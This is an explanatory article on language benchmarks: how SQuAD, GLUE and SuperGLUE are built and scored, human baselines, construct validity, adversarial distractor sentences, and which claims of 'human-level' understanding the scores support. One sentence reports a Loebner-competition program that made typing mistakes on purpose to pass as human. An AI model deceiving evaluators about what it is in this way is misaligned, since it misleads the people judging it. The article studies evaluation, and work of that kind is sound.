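# Stating what a language benchmark tests: task, data source, application and required knowledge

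## Language benchmarks and the scores they give

A language benchmark is a fixed set of questions about text, with a rule for scoring the answers, that many researchers use to compare computer systems. Today the systems are mostly language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and then classify or produce text themselves. A program compares each system's answers with a key and computes a score. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, and readers often take them as evidence of how well machines understand language. Whether the scores support that conclusion depends on what the test contains.

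An *item* is one question or example in a benchmark. The *task* is the kind of problem the items pose, defined by its input and expected output, and the *metric* is the rule that turns answers into a numerical score. Bowman and Dahl (2021) distinguish between a task and a benchmark in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* For example, answering multiple-choice questions about a passage is a task. The Cosmos benchmark is one attempt to test it, using a particular sample of English personal narratives and scoring the share of correct choices. Another benchmark could test the same task on legal contracts and rank the same systems differently.

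### From an answer to a score

In an invented item, the passage reads, "The ferry leaves at nine, except on Sundays, when it leaves at noon." The question is when the ferry leaves on Sundays, and the only answer in the key is "noon". A system answers "at noon".

Under the exact match metric, an answer earns a point only if it has the same words as the key, ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". The system gets 0 because its answer includes the extra word "at", which is not an article. The F1 metric gives partial credit for shared words. One of the answer's two words is in the key, so precision is 1/2, and the answer contains the key's only word, so recall is 1. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0.67 here. If the system answers three more items perfectly, its average over the four is 75% by exact match and 92% by F1.

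*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models and found that 81.3% used exact match for at least part of their scoring. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers often cannot tell whether a one-point lead is due to chance.

### Narrow beginnings

Shared tests of this kind grew out of speech recognition and machine translation. Liberman traces their history in *Fred Jelinek*, a 2010 obituary of the engineer who championed statistical methods at IBM. In 1969 John R. Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, published a letter accusing speech researchers of building elaborate systems from which nobody learned anything clear. Jelinek's group got around this criticism by comparing algorithms on fixed training and test data, using an automatically computed metric. In 1986 Charles Wayne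 adopted the idea for a new speech programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, and had competing research groups share the data and the metric. This became the common task framework. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, list its parts as public training data, a set of competitors, and a referee who scores their entries. The early tasks had practical uses, such as transcribing speech or translating text. Raji and colleagues argue that the framework lost this connection to practical uses when researchers applied it to abilities as broad as language understanding.

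### Inference, reading and common sense

Most of the items in the benchmarks below belong to one of three families.

In *natural language inference*, also called textual entailment, a system reads two texts and decides whether the first supports the second. In one item, the first text reports that Dana Reeve, the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer. The second states that Christopher Reeve had an accident. He did have one, but the correct label is "not entailed" because the first text doesn't establish it. Some versions split "not entailed" into two labels, one for statements that the first text contradicts and one for statements that it leaves open.

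In *reading comprehension* the system gets a passage and a question about it. One passage explains that precipitation "falls under gravity", and the question is what causes precipitation to fall. The system has to recognise that "under" here introduces a cause, not a place.

*Commonsense reasoning* items require everyday knowledge that the text leaves out. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* gives the example of someone who pours water from a bottle into a cup "until it was full". Here "it" refers to the cup, but if the last word were "empty", "it" would refer to the bottle. Grammar alone can't determine the answer, because the two sentences have the same structure. Such items are called Winograd schemas, after the language researcher Terry Winograd.

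The families overlap, and researchers convert items from one into another, so a component's name is a poor guide to what its items contain.

### SQuAD

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset is a reading comprehension benchmark. In *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) randomly chose 536 of the 10,000 most prominent English Wikipedia articles and hired crowdworkers, people who do small paid jobs online, to write questions about them. Workers had about four minutes per paragraph to write up to five questions and highlight the answer to each. The instructions encouraged workers to ask hard questions in their own words, and the web page disabled copying and pasting. The dataset contains 107,785 questions.

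Under this procedure, every answer is a stretch of words from the passage, which makes scoring easy but excludes questions that call for a summary or a judgement. The question writers could see the answers, unlike people who ask because they want to know. In the portion that Rajpurkar and colleagues analysed, about half of the answers are names, dates or other numbers. According to *Question Answering Survey* (2021), a later version, SQuAD 2.0, added 53,775 questions that cannot be answered from the passage, so a system also has to recognise when to give no answer.

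### GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a set of nine English tasks. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) built all nine on existing datasets.

| GLUE component | What the system must decide | Source of the text | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is this sentence grammatical English? | Linguistics books and articles | Matthews correlation |
| SST-2 | Is this sentence positive or negative? | Film reviews | Accuracy |
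| MRPC | Do these two sentences mean the same? | Online news | Accuracy, F1 |
| QQP | Do these two questions mean the same? | Quora, a question-and-answer site | Accuracy, F1 |
| STS-B | How similar are these sentences, from 1 to 5? | Headlines, captions, inference data | Two correlations |
| MNLI | Does text 1 entail text 2, contradict it, or neither? | Ten sources, including speech, fiction and government reports | Accuracy |
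| QNLI | Does this sentence answer this question? | SQuAD, hence Wikipedia | Accuracy |
| RTE | Does text 1 entail text 2? | News, Wikipedia | Accuracy |
| WNLI | Does the sentence entail a copy with its pronoun filled in? | Fiction | Accuracy |

A year later, much the same team released *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), a harder successor with eight tasks. They put out a public call for tasks and received about 30 proposals. They ran BERT, a leading model of the time, on the candidates that met their conditions, and dropped those on which it came close to human scores. Selecting tasks by one model's scores in 2019 was a sensible way to leave room for progress, but the eight that remained are a poor survey of a language.

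| SuperGLUE component | What the system must decide | Source of the text | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Yes or no, given a passage and a question? | Google queries, Wikipedia | Accuracy |
| CB | Does the writer hold a clause in the text to be true, false, or neither? | *Wall Street Journal*, British fiction, Switchboard conversations | Accuracy, F1 |
| COPA | Which of two sentences is the likelier cause or effect? | Handwritten, on topics from blogs and a photography encyclopedia | Accuracy |
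| MultiRC | Which of the listed answers are true? | Seven domains, including news, fiction and history | F1, exact match |
| ReCoRD | Which name fills the gap in a sentence about this article? | CNN, *Daily Mail* | F1, exact match |
| RTE | As in GLUE | As in GLUE | Accuracy |
| WiC | Does this word have the same sense in both texts? | WordNet, VerbNet, Wiktionary | Accuracy |
| WSC | Does this pronoun refer to this noun? | Fiction | Accuracy |

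GLUE and SuperGLUE each score a system by averaging its task scores with equal weight. The SuperGLUE paper attributes this choice to the lack of "a fair criterion" for any other weighting. Items in smaller tasks therefore count for much more. WNLI has 146 test items and QQP has 391,000, so one WNLI item moves the GLUE average roughly 2,700 times as far as one QQP item. The average also mixes different metrics. Random guessing scores about 50 on a balanced yes-or-no task measured by accuracy and 0 on CoLA, which is measured by a correlation. A program that always gives the most common answer averages 47.1 on SuperGLUE.

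"General" had a fairly specific meaning here. Most systems in 2018 handled one task and performed poorly on unfamiliar data. Wang and colleagues wanted systems whose handling of language was "not exclusive to a single task, genre, or dataset", and they included tasks with little training data so that a model would need to apply what it had learned from the others. The SuperGLUE paper refers to "general-purpose language understanding technologies for English". It limits the tasks to ones that most college-educated English speakers can do without specialist knowledge, and that have simple inputs and outputs and can be scored automatically. These conditions exclude medical notes, scientific papers and some tasks in which the system writes its own text. Raji and colleagues accept that transfer between tasks is a kind of generality that could be defined and tested, but they object to the wider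 reading, in which a high average score represents understanding of English.

### Human baselines

A human baseline is the score that people get on a benchmark's items, and leaderboards print it beside the systems' scores. This baseline depends heavily on who answered and how the researchers combined their answers.

For SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least three answers to each test question and scored the second, as the human answer, against the others. People scored 77.0 on exact match and 86.8 on F1. Most of the shortfall came from harmless differences in how many words a worker highlighted, such as "monsoon trough" versus "movement of the monsoon trough". *NewsQA* (2016) measured human F1 on SQuAD at 80.7 with a different method, while *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) gives 91.2. A system with an F1 of 85 would therefore be above the human level given in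 *NewsQA* but below the 2020 figure.

GLUE was released without a human baseline for its nine tasks. Nangia and Bowman (2019) provided a baseline of 87.1 in *Human vs. Muppet*. Crowdworkers practised on 20 examples of each task, then labelled up to 500 test items, and the majority vote of five workers was used as the human answer. On the Quora questions, the crowdworkers got an F1 of 59.5 and BERT got 72.1. BERT was trained on 364,000 labelled pairs, while Nangia and Bowman could not find concise instructions that matched the labels in the data. BERT's lead on this task is probably due in part to familiarity with one website's labelling habits. Expertise also affects human scores. The crowdworkers scored 66.4 on grammaticality, while linguistics PhD students in an earlier study scored 71.3.

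SuperGLUE's human score of 89.8 combines new estimates with ones reused from earlier papers for WiC, MultiRC, RTE and ReCoRD (*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, 2023). For the other tasks, Wang and colleagues again took the majority vote of five crowdworkers, on 100 random items per task or, for WSC, the whole test set. The human score on COPA is 100, but no errors in 100 items is still compatible with a true error rate of about 3%.

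### What an exam mark measures

Psychologists and educators studied the meaning of test scores long before anyone tested a language model. One of their terms is *content validity*, which is how well a test's items represent all parts of the ability or subject it claims to measure. Suppose a history teacher covers ten topics in a year and sets an exam with forty questions, thirty of them on the French Revolution. The exam lacks content validity because a high mark is good evidence that a student knows the French Revolution but weak evidence that they know the other nine topics. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes the standard way to secure content validity, which is to define the whole universe of possible items and then sample from it systematically.

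Suppose the teacher now writes in a report that a pupil reasons well about historical evidence. Nobody can observe such reasoning directly or list every question it covers. It is a *construct*, an ability that the teacher infers from the pupil's test answers. *Construct validity* is how far the marks support claims about that ability. A pupil who memorised model essays could earn the same mark without having it.

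Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to support using the test to predict sweating. To claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety, the tester needs further studies to rule out other explanations, such as the possibility that it measures academic ambition. Specialists therefore judge whether an interpretation of the scores is valid, not whether the test is. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) restates this point for tests of people who work with AI. The history exam, for example, may be valid evidence that students know the syllabus but poor evidence of their reasoning.

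*A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) states that a language model's benchmark scores are meaningful only to the extent that the items represent the intended domain. In Bean and colleagues' account of GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match. A computer runs only the task and the metric, while the construct is used to interpret the result. Their example of a content problem is a benchmark that borrows questions from an exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with, so the score does not predict how a model will do on larger ones. In their review, 53.4% of the articles offered some evidence of construct validity.

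### Saturation

Current models have largely saturated these older tests, scoring so close to the maximum that the results no longer separate better systems from worse ones. GLUE stayed useful for about a year. Its best average score rose from 70.0 at launch to 88.4 in early July 2019, above the human score of 87.1. By 2021, Bowman and Dahl considered all eight SuperGLUE tasks effectively saturated and reported that systems had long since passed the human score on SQuAD 2.0. They added that systems at the top of such leaderboards could still fail badly on simple cases that target the skills being tested.

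The same thing has kept happening to newer tests. In November 2025 Bean and colleagues described standard benchmarks as "now quickly becoming saturated", with attention moving to general-purpose abilities. These abilities are harder to define than the answer to a question about a Wikipedia paragraph. Nearly half of the articles in their review that defined what they were measuring used a definition that other researchers would contest.

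## The step from a test score to a claim of general language understanding

Systems passed the human score on SQuAD, then on GLUE, then on SuperGLUE. Each time, someone announced more than the test had measured.

### Three "human-level" results

In January 2018, Alibaba and Microsoft each reported a system that had beaten people on SQuAD. According to Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018), Alibaba's system scored 82.44 and Microsoft's 82.650, against a human score of 82.304. Microsoft claimed in a headline on its *News & features* page that its AI could answer questions about a document "as well as a person". CNN wrote that computers were "getting better than humans at reading". Full Fact rejected CNN's claim two weeks later in *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018).

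The scores were exact match percentages on the test portion of SQuAD, about a tenth of the dataset. A lead of 0.136 points on roughly ten thousand questions is about 14 questions. Fortune's figure of more than 100,000 questions is the size of the whole dataset, most of which is training data. People still scored higher on F1. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) states that a system first passed the human F1 of 91.2 in September 2018.

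The human score was a modest standard too. The crowdworkers whose answers produced it were paid $9 an hour, and Rajpurkar and colleagues suggested they answer five questions every two minutes, which comes to six cents an answer. In an example from Full Fact, one person answered a question about the home of the Scottish Parliament with "Edinburgh" and two answered "Scottish Parliament building". All three had presumably understood the paragraph, but their disagreement lowered the human score. Yoav Goldberg, a language processing researcher at Bar-Ilan University, told The Verge that the human score was meant to check the quality of the data, not people's abilities. In the same article, which downes.ca reproduces, Percy Liang, one of SQuAD's creators, said that even elementary school comprehension exercises are harder, because they include questions about why someone did something.

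Within months, the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 again opened a wide gap between systems and people. In *Know What You Don't Know* (2018), which introduced these questions, the best system scored 66.3 F1 and people scored 89.5, a gap of 23.2 points. The gap for a similar system on the original test was 5.4 points. A program that leaves every question unanswered scores 48.9 on the new version. Systems passed the human score on this version too, in March 2019.

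By July 2019, the best system scored 1.3 points higher than people on GLUE. According to Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?*, Samuel Bowman of New York University, who helped create GLUE, had wanted measurable evidence of "bona fide, human-style reading comprehension in English". But each of GLUE's nine tasks involves reading at most a short pair of texts.

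Much of that lead may also come from the Quora question pairs, where BERT scored 12.6 F1 points higher than the crowdworkers, probably helped by its familiarity with the site's labels. GLUE averages that F1 with accuracy and then averages over the nine tasks, so the F1 lead alone adds 0.7 points to the overall score. If the 2019 leader did about as well as BERT on Quora, those 0.7 points are more than half of its margin over people.

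In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its model DeBERTa had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE, where the overall score is an average over eight English tasks. The company called this "an important milestone toward general AI", which Raji and colleagues quote as an example of how marketing distorts benchmark results.

### The museum of everything

Raji and colleagues take their title from a children's book in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world, but where a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. They think a benchmark can no more cover general language understanding than the museum can hold everything, and that adding more tasks would not help. They argue this from how researchers choose the tasks, what the tasks mix together, and the nature of data.

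#### Tasks chosen for convenience

Raji and colleagues would expect the tasks in a real test of a cognitive ability to be chosen systematically or drawn from a theory of that ability. SuperGLUE's organisers instead chose from the proposals they received, and dropped some for reasons such as licensing and awkward formats. Raji and colleagues attribute this process to GLUE, whose tasks were selected no more systematically. They find that the resulting set of tasks covers particularly little negation and pragmatics, which is what speakers convey beyond the literal meaning of their words.

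Because the eight tasks were chosen for convenience, their average score can't be treated as an estimate of performance on English tasks in general. Nobody has described that larger set of tasks or sampled from it. A polling company that questions only the people who walk past its office has the same problem, since it can't report what the country thinks, however many people it stops. The average is also hard to interpret, a point that Raji and colleagues take from the machine learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff. An accuracy of 80% may be enough for sorting irises but not for telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, so the mean of two such scores is not much use.

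The scores are still useful for comparing systems. If one system beats another by a wide margin on all eight tasks, it is better at those tasks, whatever the reason for choosing them. It is also hard to say what a benchmark that met the requirement would look like, because there is no agreed theory of language understanding from which to derive a list of tasks.

#### Knowledge of language and knowledge of the world

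A person who has learned how "not", "unless" and "every" work in English can use that knowledge to read a recipe or a contract. Knowledge of the world carries over less easily, and there is always more of it to learn. Knowing what happens when someone pours water into a cup doesn't help with mortgage law. Raji and colleagues object that GLUE and SuperGLUE treat these two kinds of knowledge as problems of the same size. They point to GLUE's diagnostic set, an extra group of items for analysing errors, whose description lists world knowledge and logical operators side by side.

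Raji and colleagues accept that understanding requires both knowledge of language and knowledge of the world, so it would be odd to remove either from a test of understanding. The two are also hard to separate within a single test item. When Rajpurkar and colleagues labelled 192 SQuAD questions by hand, they judged that 9.1% needed world knowledge to connect the question with the passage. One of these asks which governing bodies have veto power, and the passage mentions the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union. Knowing that a parliament is a governing body could be knowledge of a fact about Europe or part of knowing what the word "parliament" means.

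The objection applies more strongly to the conclusions people draw from the score. A reader can't tell from a single number whether a system lost points on grammar or on facts. A few hundred well-chosen items might cover the main uses of negation in English, but no number of items could cover all the facts about the world. A high score is therefore better evidence that a system can handle new sentences containing "unless" than that it can handle new topics.

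#### Data from somewhere in particular

GLUE and SuperGLUE test English, and Raji and colleagues describe the texts as a very specific subset of American English. Making a dataset larger does not solve this problem. ImageNet, the paper's other main case, is a huge collection of labelled pictures, but 45% of the images in its 2011 version came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. Raji and colleagues conclude that no dataset is neutral and that none can represent language or vision as a whole.

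Every dataset consists of specific texts, so that fact alone can't rule out a wider conclusion. A driving test takes place on particular roads, and examiners still infer from it how someone will drive on others. Whether a benchmark score supports a wider claim depends on how much the score changes when the texts change. For SQuAD, some evidence comes from an experiment cited in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (Sugawara and Tsugita, 2023), in which researchers collected similar questions about other texts, including newspaper articles and product reviews. Average scores fell considerably across a broad range of systems. SQuAD scores can therefore still support a claim about answering questions on Wikipedia, but not one about reading in general.

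Together, the premises show that a high average on GLUE or SuperGLUE isn't enough to establish general language understanding. They don't show that no collection of tests could ever support a broad claim, because that stronger conclusion rests only on the data being specific. Raji and colleagues want to keep benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks. For broader questions, they recommend other methods, such as systematic test suites, audits, and experiments that remove one component of a system at a time.

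### Why GLUE combines unlike tasks

Wang and colleagues combined the tasks to measure *transfer*, in which a system uses something it learned elsewhere to perform a task. This purpose does not depend on the tasks covering the whole language.

Suppose a task has too few training examples for a system to learn it from them alone. A researcher trains one copy of a system on only these examples. A second copy first learns from other tasks, or from a large amount of ordinary text, and then from the same examples. If the second copy scores much higher, it learned something from the earlier training that helps with the task. Repeating the comparison on tasks with different texts and formats makes it less likely that the higher score came from a trick that works on only one dataset. The tasks have to be varied for this purpose, but they don't have to be a representative sample of English.

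GLUE did well on this aim. BERT's developers trained it on large amounts of text before adapting it to each task, and Raji and colleagues credit GLUE with first effectively demonstrating BERT's success. They also call GLUE's tasks "hardly diverse" compared with what people do with language. Four of the nine are forms of inference, so transfer among the tasks is weaker evidence of transfer to a different kind of task, such as summarising a meeting.

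The leaderboard average can rise without any transfer, for example when a developer makes better use of the labelled Quora pairs. To show transfer, the developer has to report each task's score with and without the earlier training.

### Understanding under a condition

Sugawara and Tsugita ask what any test of understanding could show. They return to Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which a questioner exchanges text with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. The game has known faults as a test of intelligence. A machine can do better by hiding abilities that people lack. In the Loebner competition, which used this kind of test, a winning program sometimes made typing mistakes on purpose and corrected them at human speed. People can also fail the test, and judges in the same competition mistook a person for a machine because the person wrote long, well-informed paragraphs.

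Sugawara and Tsugita adopt a different reading of the imitation game, proposed by the philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in which intelligence is like colour. A thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions, and a machine is intelligent if it appears so to an average questioner. They keep the observer but replace the game with a scored test, and they add a condition that limits the claim.

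According to Formulation 4.1, a system *x* understands language under a condition *c* if and only if an average observer's subjective probability that it does, given how *x* performed on a test under *c*, is above a threshold. The *target condition* *c* includes the skills, the task, the data source, the format of inputs and outputs, and the potential applications.

In symbols, let *U*(*x*, *c*) be the hypothesis that *x* understands language under *c*, *E*(*x*, *c*) the test result, *P* the observer's probability and *t* the threshold. Then:

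*x* understands language under *c* ⇔ *P*( *U*(*x*, *c*) | *E*(*x*, *c*) ) > *t*

The vertical bar means "given". Since "understands" appears on both sides, the formula can't define understanding, and Sugawara and Tsugita do not intend it to. The people with a stake in the result decide what counts as understanding for their purpose. The test then gives them inductive evidence, which makes the hypothesis more or less probable without proving it. A checklist of 16 questions helps them judge how good that evidence is.

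Taken literally, the "if and only if" means that two hospitals with the same system and the same test results could set their thresholds at 0.80 and 0.95 and truthfully make opposite statements about whether it understands. The system would also stop understanding if observers became stricter. The formulation works better as a rule for accepting a claim than as an account of what makes the claim true. Sugawara and Tsugita lean toward this reading when they call it an epistemological view, meaning one about how people know. They also allow that it may be theoretically incomplete.

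### An example with probabilities

Suppose a museum wants a program that answers visitors' factual questions by highlighting a phrase in an English Wikipedia paragraph. For this purpose, the museum says a system understands if it can match a question to the sentence that answers it, not just to one that shares its words. The staff start with a probability of 0.30 that the system can do this, and they will accept the claim that it understands if the probability rises above 0.80. Both numbers are invented.

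The system gets a high score on SQuAD. The staff think that a system with the ability would do so with probability 0.90. A system that only matches words would also do fairly well, because matching words works on many SQuAD items, so they put its chance of a high score at 0.60. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

0.30 × 0.90 ÷ (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 0.27 ÷ 0.69 = 0.39.

The score has raised the probability, but not nearly enough. The staff now add to each paragraph a sentence that repeats words from the question without answering it. They think that a system with the ability would keep its high score with probability 0.90, and a word matcher with probability 0.10. If the score holds up, the probability rises from 0.39 to 0.85 and the museum accepts the claim. If the score collapses, it falls to 0.07. (The calculation assumes that the two results are independent once it is settled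 whether the system has the ability.)

The strength of the evidence depends on how differently systems with and without the ability would perform. A high SQuAD score is only 1.5 times as likely from a system with the ability as from one without it, whereas a high score with the extra sentences is nine times as likely. The strength also depends on the target condition. Suppose a law firm wants a system that reads contracts, and starts with a probability of 0.10 that a particular system can. If the probability of a high SQuAD score is 0.90 for systems that can read contracts and 0.80 for systems that can't, a high score raises the firm's probability only to 0.11.

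Some observers would disagree with the "average observer". A sceptical curator who initially gave the claim a probability of 0.05 would raise it to only 0.42 after both good results, and would still reject the claim. Further tests could narrow the gap between her and her colleagues, provided they agree on what they are testing for.

### The opposite error

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added distracting sentences to SQuAD paragraphs. In one paragraph, John Elway leads the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question is which quarterback was 38 in that game. After Jia and Liang appended the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV," a system that had correctly answered "John Elway" answered "Jeff Dean" instead.

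Their program builds such a sentence from the question. It swaps names and numbers for similar ones and other words for their opposites, picks a false answer of the same type as the true one, and combines the altered question and false answer into a statement. Crowdworkers then correct the grammar and discard any sentence that contradicts the true answer. Each question has up to five of these distractors, and the researchers score each system on the one that produces its worst answer. Across 16 published systems and 1,000 questions, the average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. With a single distractor chosen at random, it fell to 46.6.

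People's F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5 with the most damaging distractor, but only to 89.2 with a random one. Some of the larger drop comes from the method, since anyone who answers up to five versions of a question has several chances to make a mistake. By contrast, the added sentence was the source of the wrong answer in 96.6% of the failures that Jia and Liang examined from four systems.

Training on such items helped less than it first seemed to. One system scored 34.8 with distractors before the extra training and 70.4 after it. When Jia and Liang moved the distractor from the end of the paragraph to the start and changed the set of false answers, the retrained system's score fell to 39.2, apparently because it had learned to ignore the last sentence.

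These results are strong evidence that the 2017 systems often matched words where a reader would follow the meaning. Other researchers then cited them as evidence about neural networks in general. Bowman (2021) objects to this practice in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, using the example of a 2020 paper that cites Jia and Liang to support a statement about "current deep learning systems". The F1 scores Bowman collects show that the systems had changed by then.

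| System | Year | Original SQuAD | Most damaging distractor | One random distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet, several models combined | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

Between 2017 and 2019, the shortfall from a perfect score roughly halved in both distractor columns. A random distractor still lowered XLNet's score by 12 points, compared with 3.4 for people. But anyone who quoted the 2017 figures in 2020 greatly overstated the weakness of 2019 systems, and quoting them today as a limit of language models would be a worse mistake.

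Bowman calls this *underclaiming*, and finds that the slow pace of research encourages it. He sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed pretrained models. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and five examined only BERT. The choice of model can reverse a conclusion. On SuperGLUE's Winograd schemas, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa got 96% right.

Test sets that consist only of items a particular model got wrong cause a related problem. That model scores zero on them by construction, and similar models do badly whatever their ability. Since annotators disagree about many items, a researcher could build such a set against a careful human too. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on these sets are meaningless as measures of ability, and Bowman and Dahl warn that the sets obscure the abilities researchers want to measure. This objection applies less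 to Jia and Liang's distractors, because their random version doesn't depend on the system under test and people still do well on it.

Bowman also finds researchers citing a philosophical argument as if it were an experimental result. Using a thought experiment about an octopus that listens in on an undersea cable, Bender and Koller argue that a system can't learn meaning from the form of language alone. Bowman accepts this if "meaning" is the relation between language and the world outside it. The argument can't be used to predict how well a system will translate a letter or answer questions about a paragraph.

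Bowman expects that understating what systems can do will encourage reckless use, though some researchers may feel it is the safer mistake because it discourages such use. A company that sees a system working well has little reason to trust researchers who say that it understands nothing, and will then ignore their accurate warnings about bias. He proposes that anyone who reports a failure should name the kind of model and say whether it is much weaker than the best available and whether the test was designed to trick it. He does not ask for the same details about successes, because developers deliberately preserve those from one generation of models to the next.

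### Which claims survive

In 2018, two systems slightly outscored paid crowdworkers on SQuAD, by exact match, at copying the answer to a question from a Wikipedia paragraph that was certain to contain it. This was still newsworthy. Pranav Rajpurkar, another of SQuAD's creators, told The Verge that before SQuAD nobody could have said definitively that computers would ever do this as well as people. But the result doesn't support the claim that the systems were "better than humans at reading", since people were still ahead on F1 and SQuAD didn't test most of what readers do.

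Where developers report results with and without training on large amounts of ordinary text, GLUE scores support the claim that this training helps a system with a range of short English tasks. SuperGLUE scores support the claim that DeBERTa was much better than BERT at several tasks that had been hard for machines in 2019. Microsoft's claim of a "milestone toward general AI" may be true, but it needs a separate argument connecting SuperGLUE's eight tasks with general AI.

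Negative claims about language understanding also need to be limited to what was tested. Sixteen systems available in 2017 lost about half their F1 score when the paragraph contained a misleading sentence. This result doesn't show that neural networks can't understand language, or that a 2019 system would fail as badly.

A claim as broad as "this system understands English" is harder to support, but the argument does not rule it out. Anyone making the claim would have to say what counts as understanding and name a wide range of target conditions. The system would then have to do well under conditions its developers had not prepared it for. There would also have to be evidence, such as correlations between benchmarks, that results under one condition predict results under another. None of the three announcements came with such evidence.

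## What a test description should state

Anyone who wants to limit a claim to the conditions of a test has to know those conditions. Developers can set them out in a *test description*, a written statement published with the benchmark. Sugawara and Tsugita ask that it state the general goal of the test, the intended task, the test format, the data source, a potential application, and the knowledge and skills that the items require.

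Suppose a housing charity releases a benchmark called the Legal Understanding Test. The goal is to find out which systems are best at locating tenants' rights in their contracts. For each item, the task is to find the clause in a tenancy agreement that answers a given question. The format is a single clause number, which earns a point if it matches the key. The data source is 300 agreements that English letting agents issued in 2024, with questions that tenants sent to the charity's advice line. The application is a search tool for the charity's advisers, who will check every result. The items require some legal vocabulary and the ability to follow exceptions and cross-references between clauses.

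Without this description, readers have to infer what a test measures mostly from its name. Chapelle and Voss note in *Introduction to Validity Argument in Language Testing and Assessment* that people who use language exam scores typically assume the exam's name reflects the ability it measures. A reader who sees "Legal Understanding Test: 91%" may well conclude that the system understands the law, even though the test includes no statutes, court judgments or commercial contracts.

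Researchers can also mislead themselves. Psychologists use the term *researcher degrees of freedom* for the many choices researchers make in designing a study and interpreting its results. These choices raise the risk of a false positive because researchers can pick the interpretation that looks best after seeing the data. Sugawara and Tsugita see the same risk in language benchmarks. If the charity hasn't said in advance which skills its test is for, it can attribute a high score to legal reasoning and a low score to confusing contracts.

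### The validity argument

A test score is several steps away from any decision that someone bases on it. Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, proposed that testers write out each step and defend it. The result is a *validity argument*. Kane's version has four steps: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and implication. Sugawara and Tsugita prefer a six-step version that Carol Chapelle and two colleagues used for TOEFL, the Test of English as a Foreign Language. It links seven stages:

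target domain → answers to the items → observed score → expected score → construct → performance elsewhere → decision

Each arrow is an *inference*, here meaning a conclusion that a person draws, not a prediction that a model makes. An inference needs a *warrant*, the general rule that permits it, and *backing*, the evidence for that rule. When the charity turns clause numbers into a score, its warrant is that an answer is right exactly when it matches the key. The backing might be that two housing lawyers independently answered a sample of the questions and agreed with the key.

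The first inference is *domain definition*, the conclusion that the items call for the knowledge and skills that matter in the target domain. "Domain" here covers the whole target condition, whereas in language processing it usually means the source or genre of the texts. Chapelle and Voss describe an English test for military air traffic controllers, for which Moonyoung Park consulted experts, analysed course documents and ran a survey to establish what language the controllers needed. Outside experts can do something similar for a benchmark, and tell which items are missing, only if its developers state the task and skills. SQuAD's creators labelled a sample of questions by type of reasoning, so Sugawara and Tsugita could point out that the labels leave out reasoning about time and causes, which reading comprehension also involves.

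*Evaluation* turns answers into the observed score. It breaks down when readers don't know the answer format. If a system answers "clause 14(b)" and the key has "14b", an exact match metric counts a correct answer as wrong. Tests in which models locate objects in pictures have the same weakness. According to *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models* (2026), readers can't compare location scores across papers without knowing each paper's coordinate system. It also recommends counting answers that the scoring program can't read separately from wrong answers, because a combined total hides the cause of the failure.

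The next step is *generalization*, from the observed score to the expected score, which is the average a system would get over many similar tests. In machine learning, the word usually refers to how well a model performs on new data, but here it is close to reproducibility. Another team can build a similar test only if it knows where the texts came from, who wrote the questions and what instructions the writers had. Rajpurkar and colleagues gave these details for SQuAD, which let others collect comparable questions on other kinds of text. They did not calculate how much the human score would vary from one group of crowdworkers to another.

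*Explanation* connects the expected score with the construct. Suppose the right clause in the charity's test is nearly always the one that shares the most words with the question, so a program that counts shared words scores 85%. Counting words is a legitimate method if the charity describes the test only as a measure of how well systems find clauses. But if the charity claims to measure whether systems can follow exceptions, the shared words are a *shortcut*, a feature of the items that lets a system answer correctly without the intended skill. Jia and Liang's distracting sentences are damaging for the same reason, because the SQuAD paper presents the dataset as a test of comprehension.

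A missing definition can also make a system look worse than it is. In coreference tests, systems find the expressions in a text that refer to the same thing, and developers have to decide how to treat generic nouns, such as "trees" when it means trees in general. A model that learned one convention will lose points on a benchmark that follows another. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) warns that without a clear definition of what is being measured, an average F1 score can fail to separate the ability to handle new text from the ability to adapt to an unstated definition of the task.

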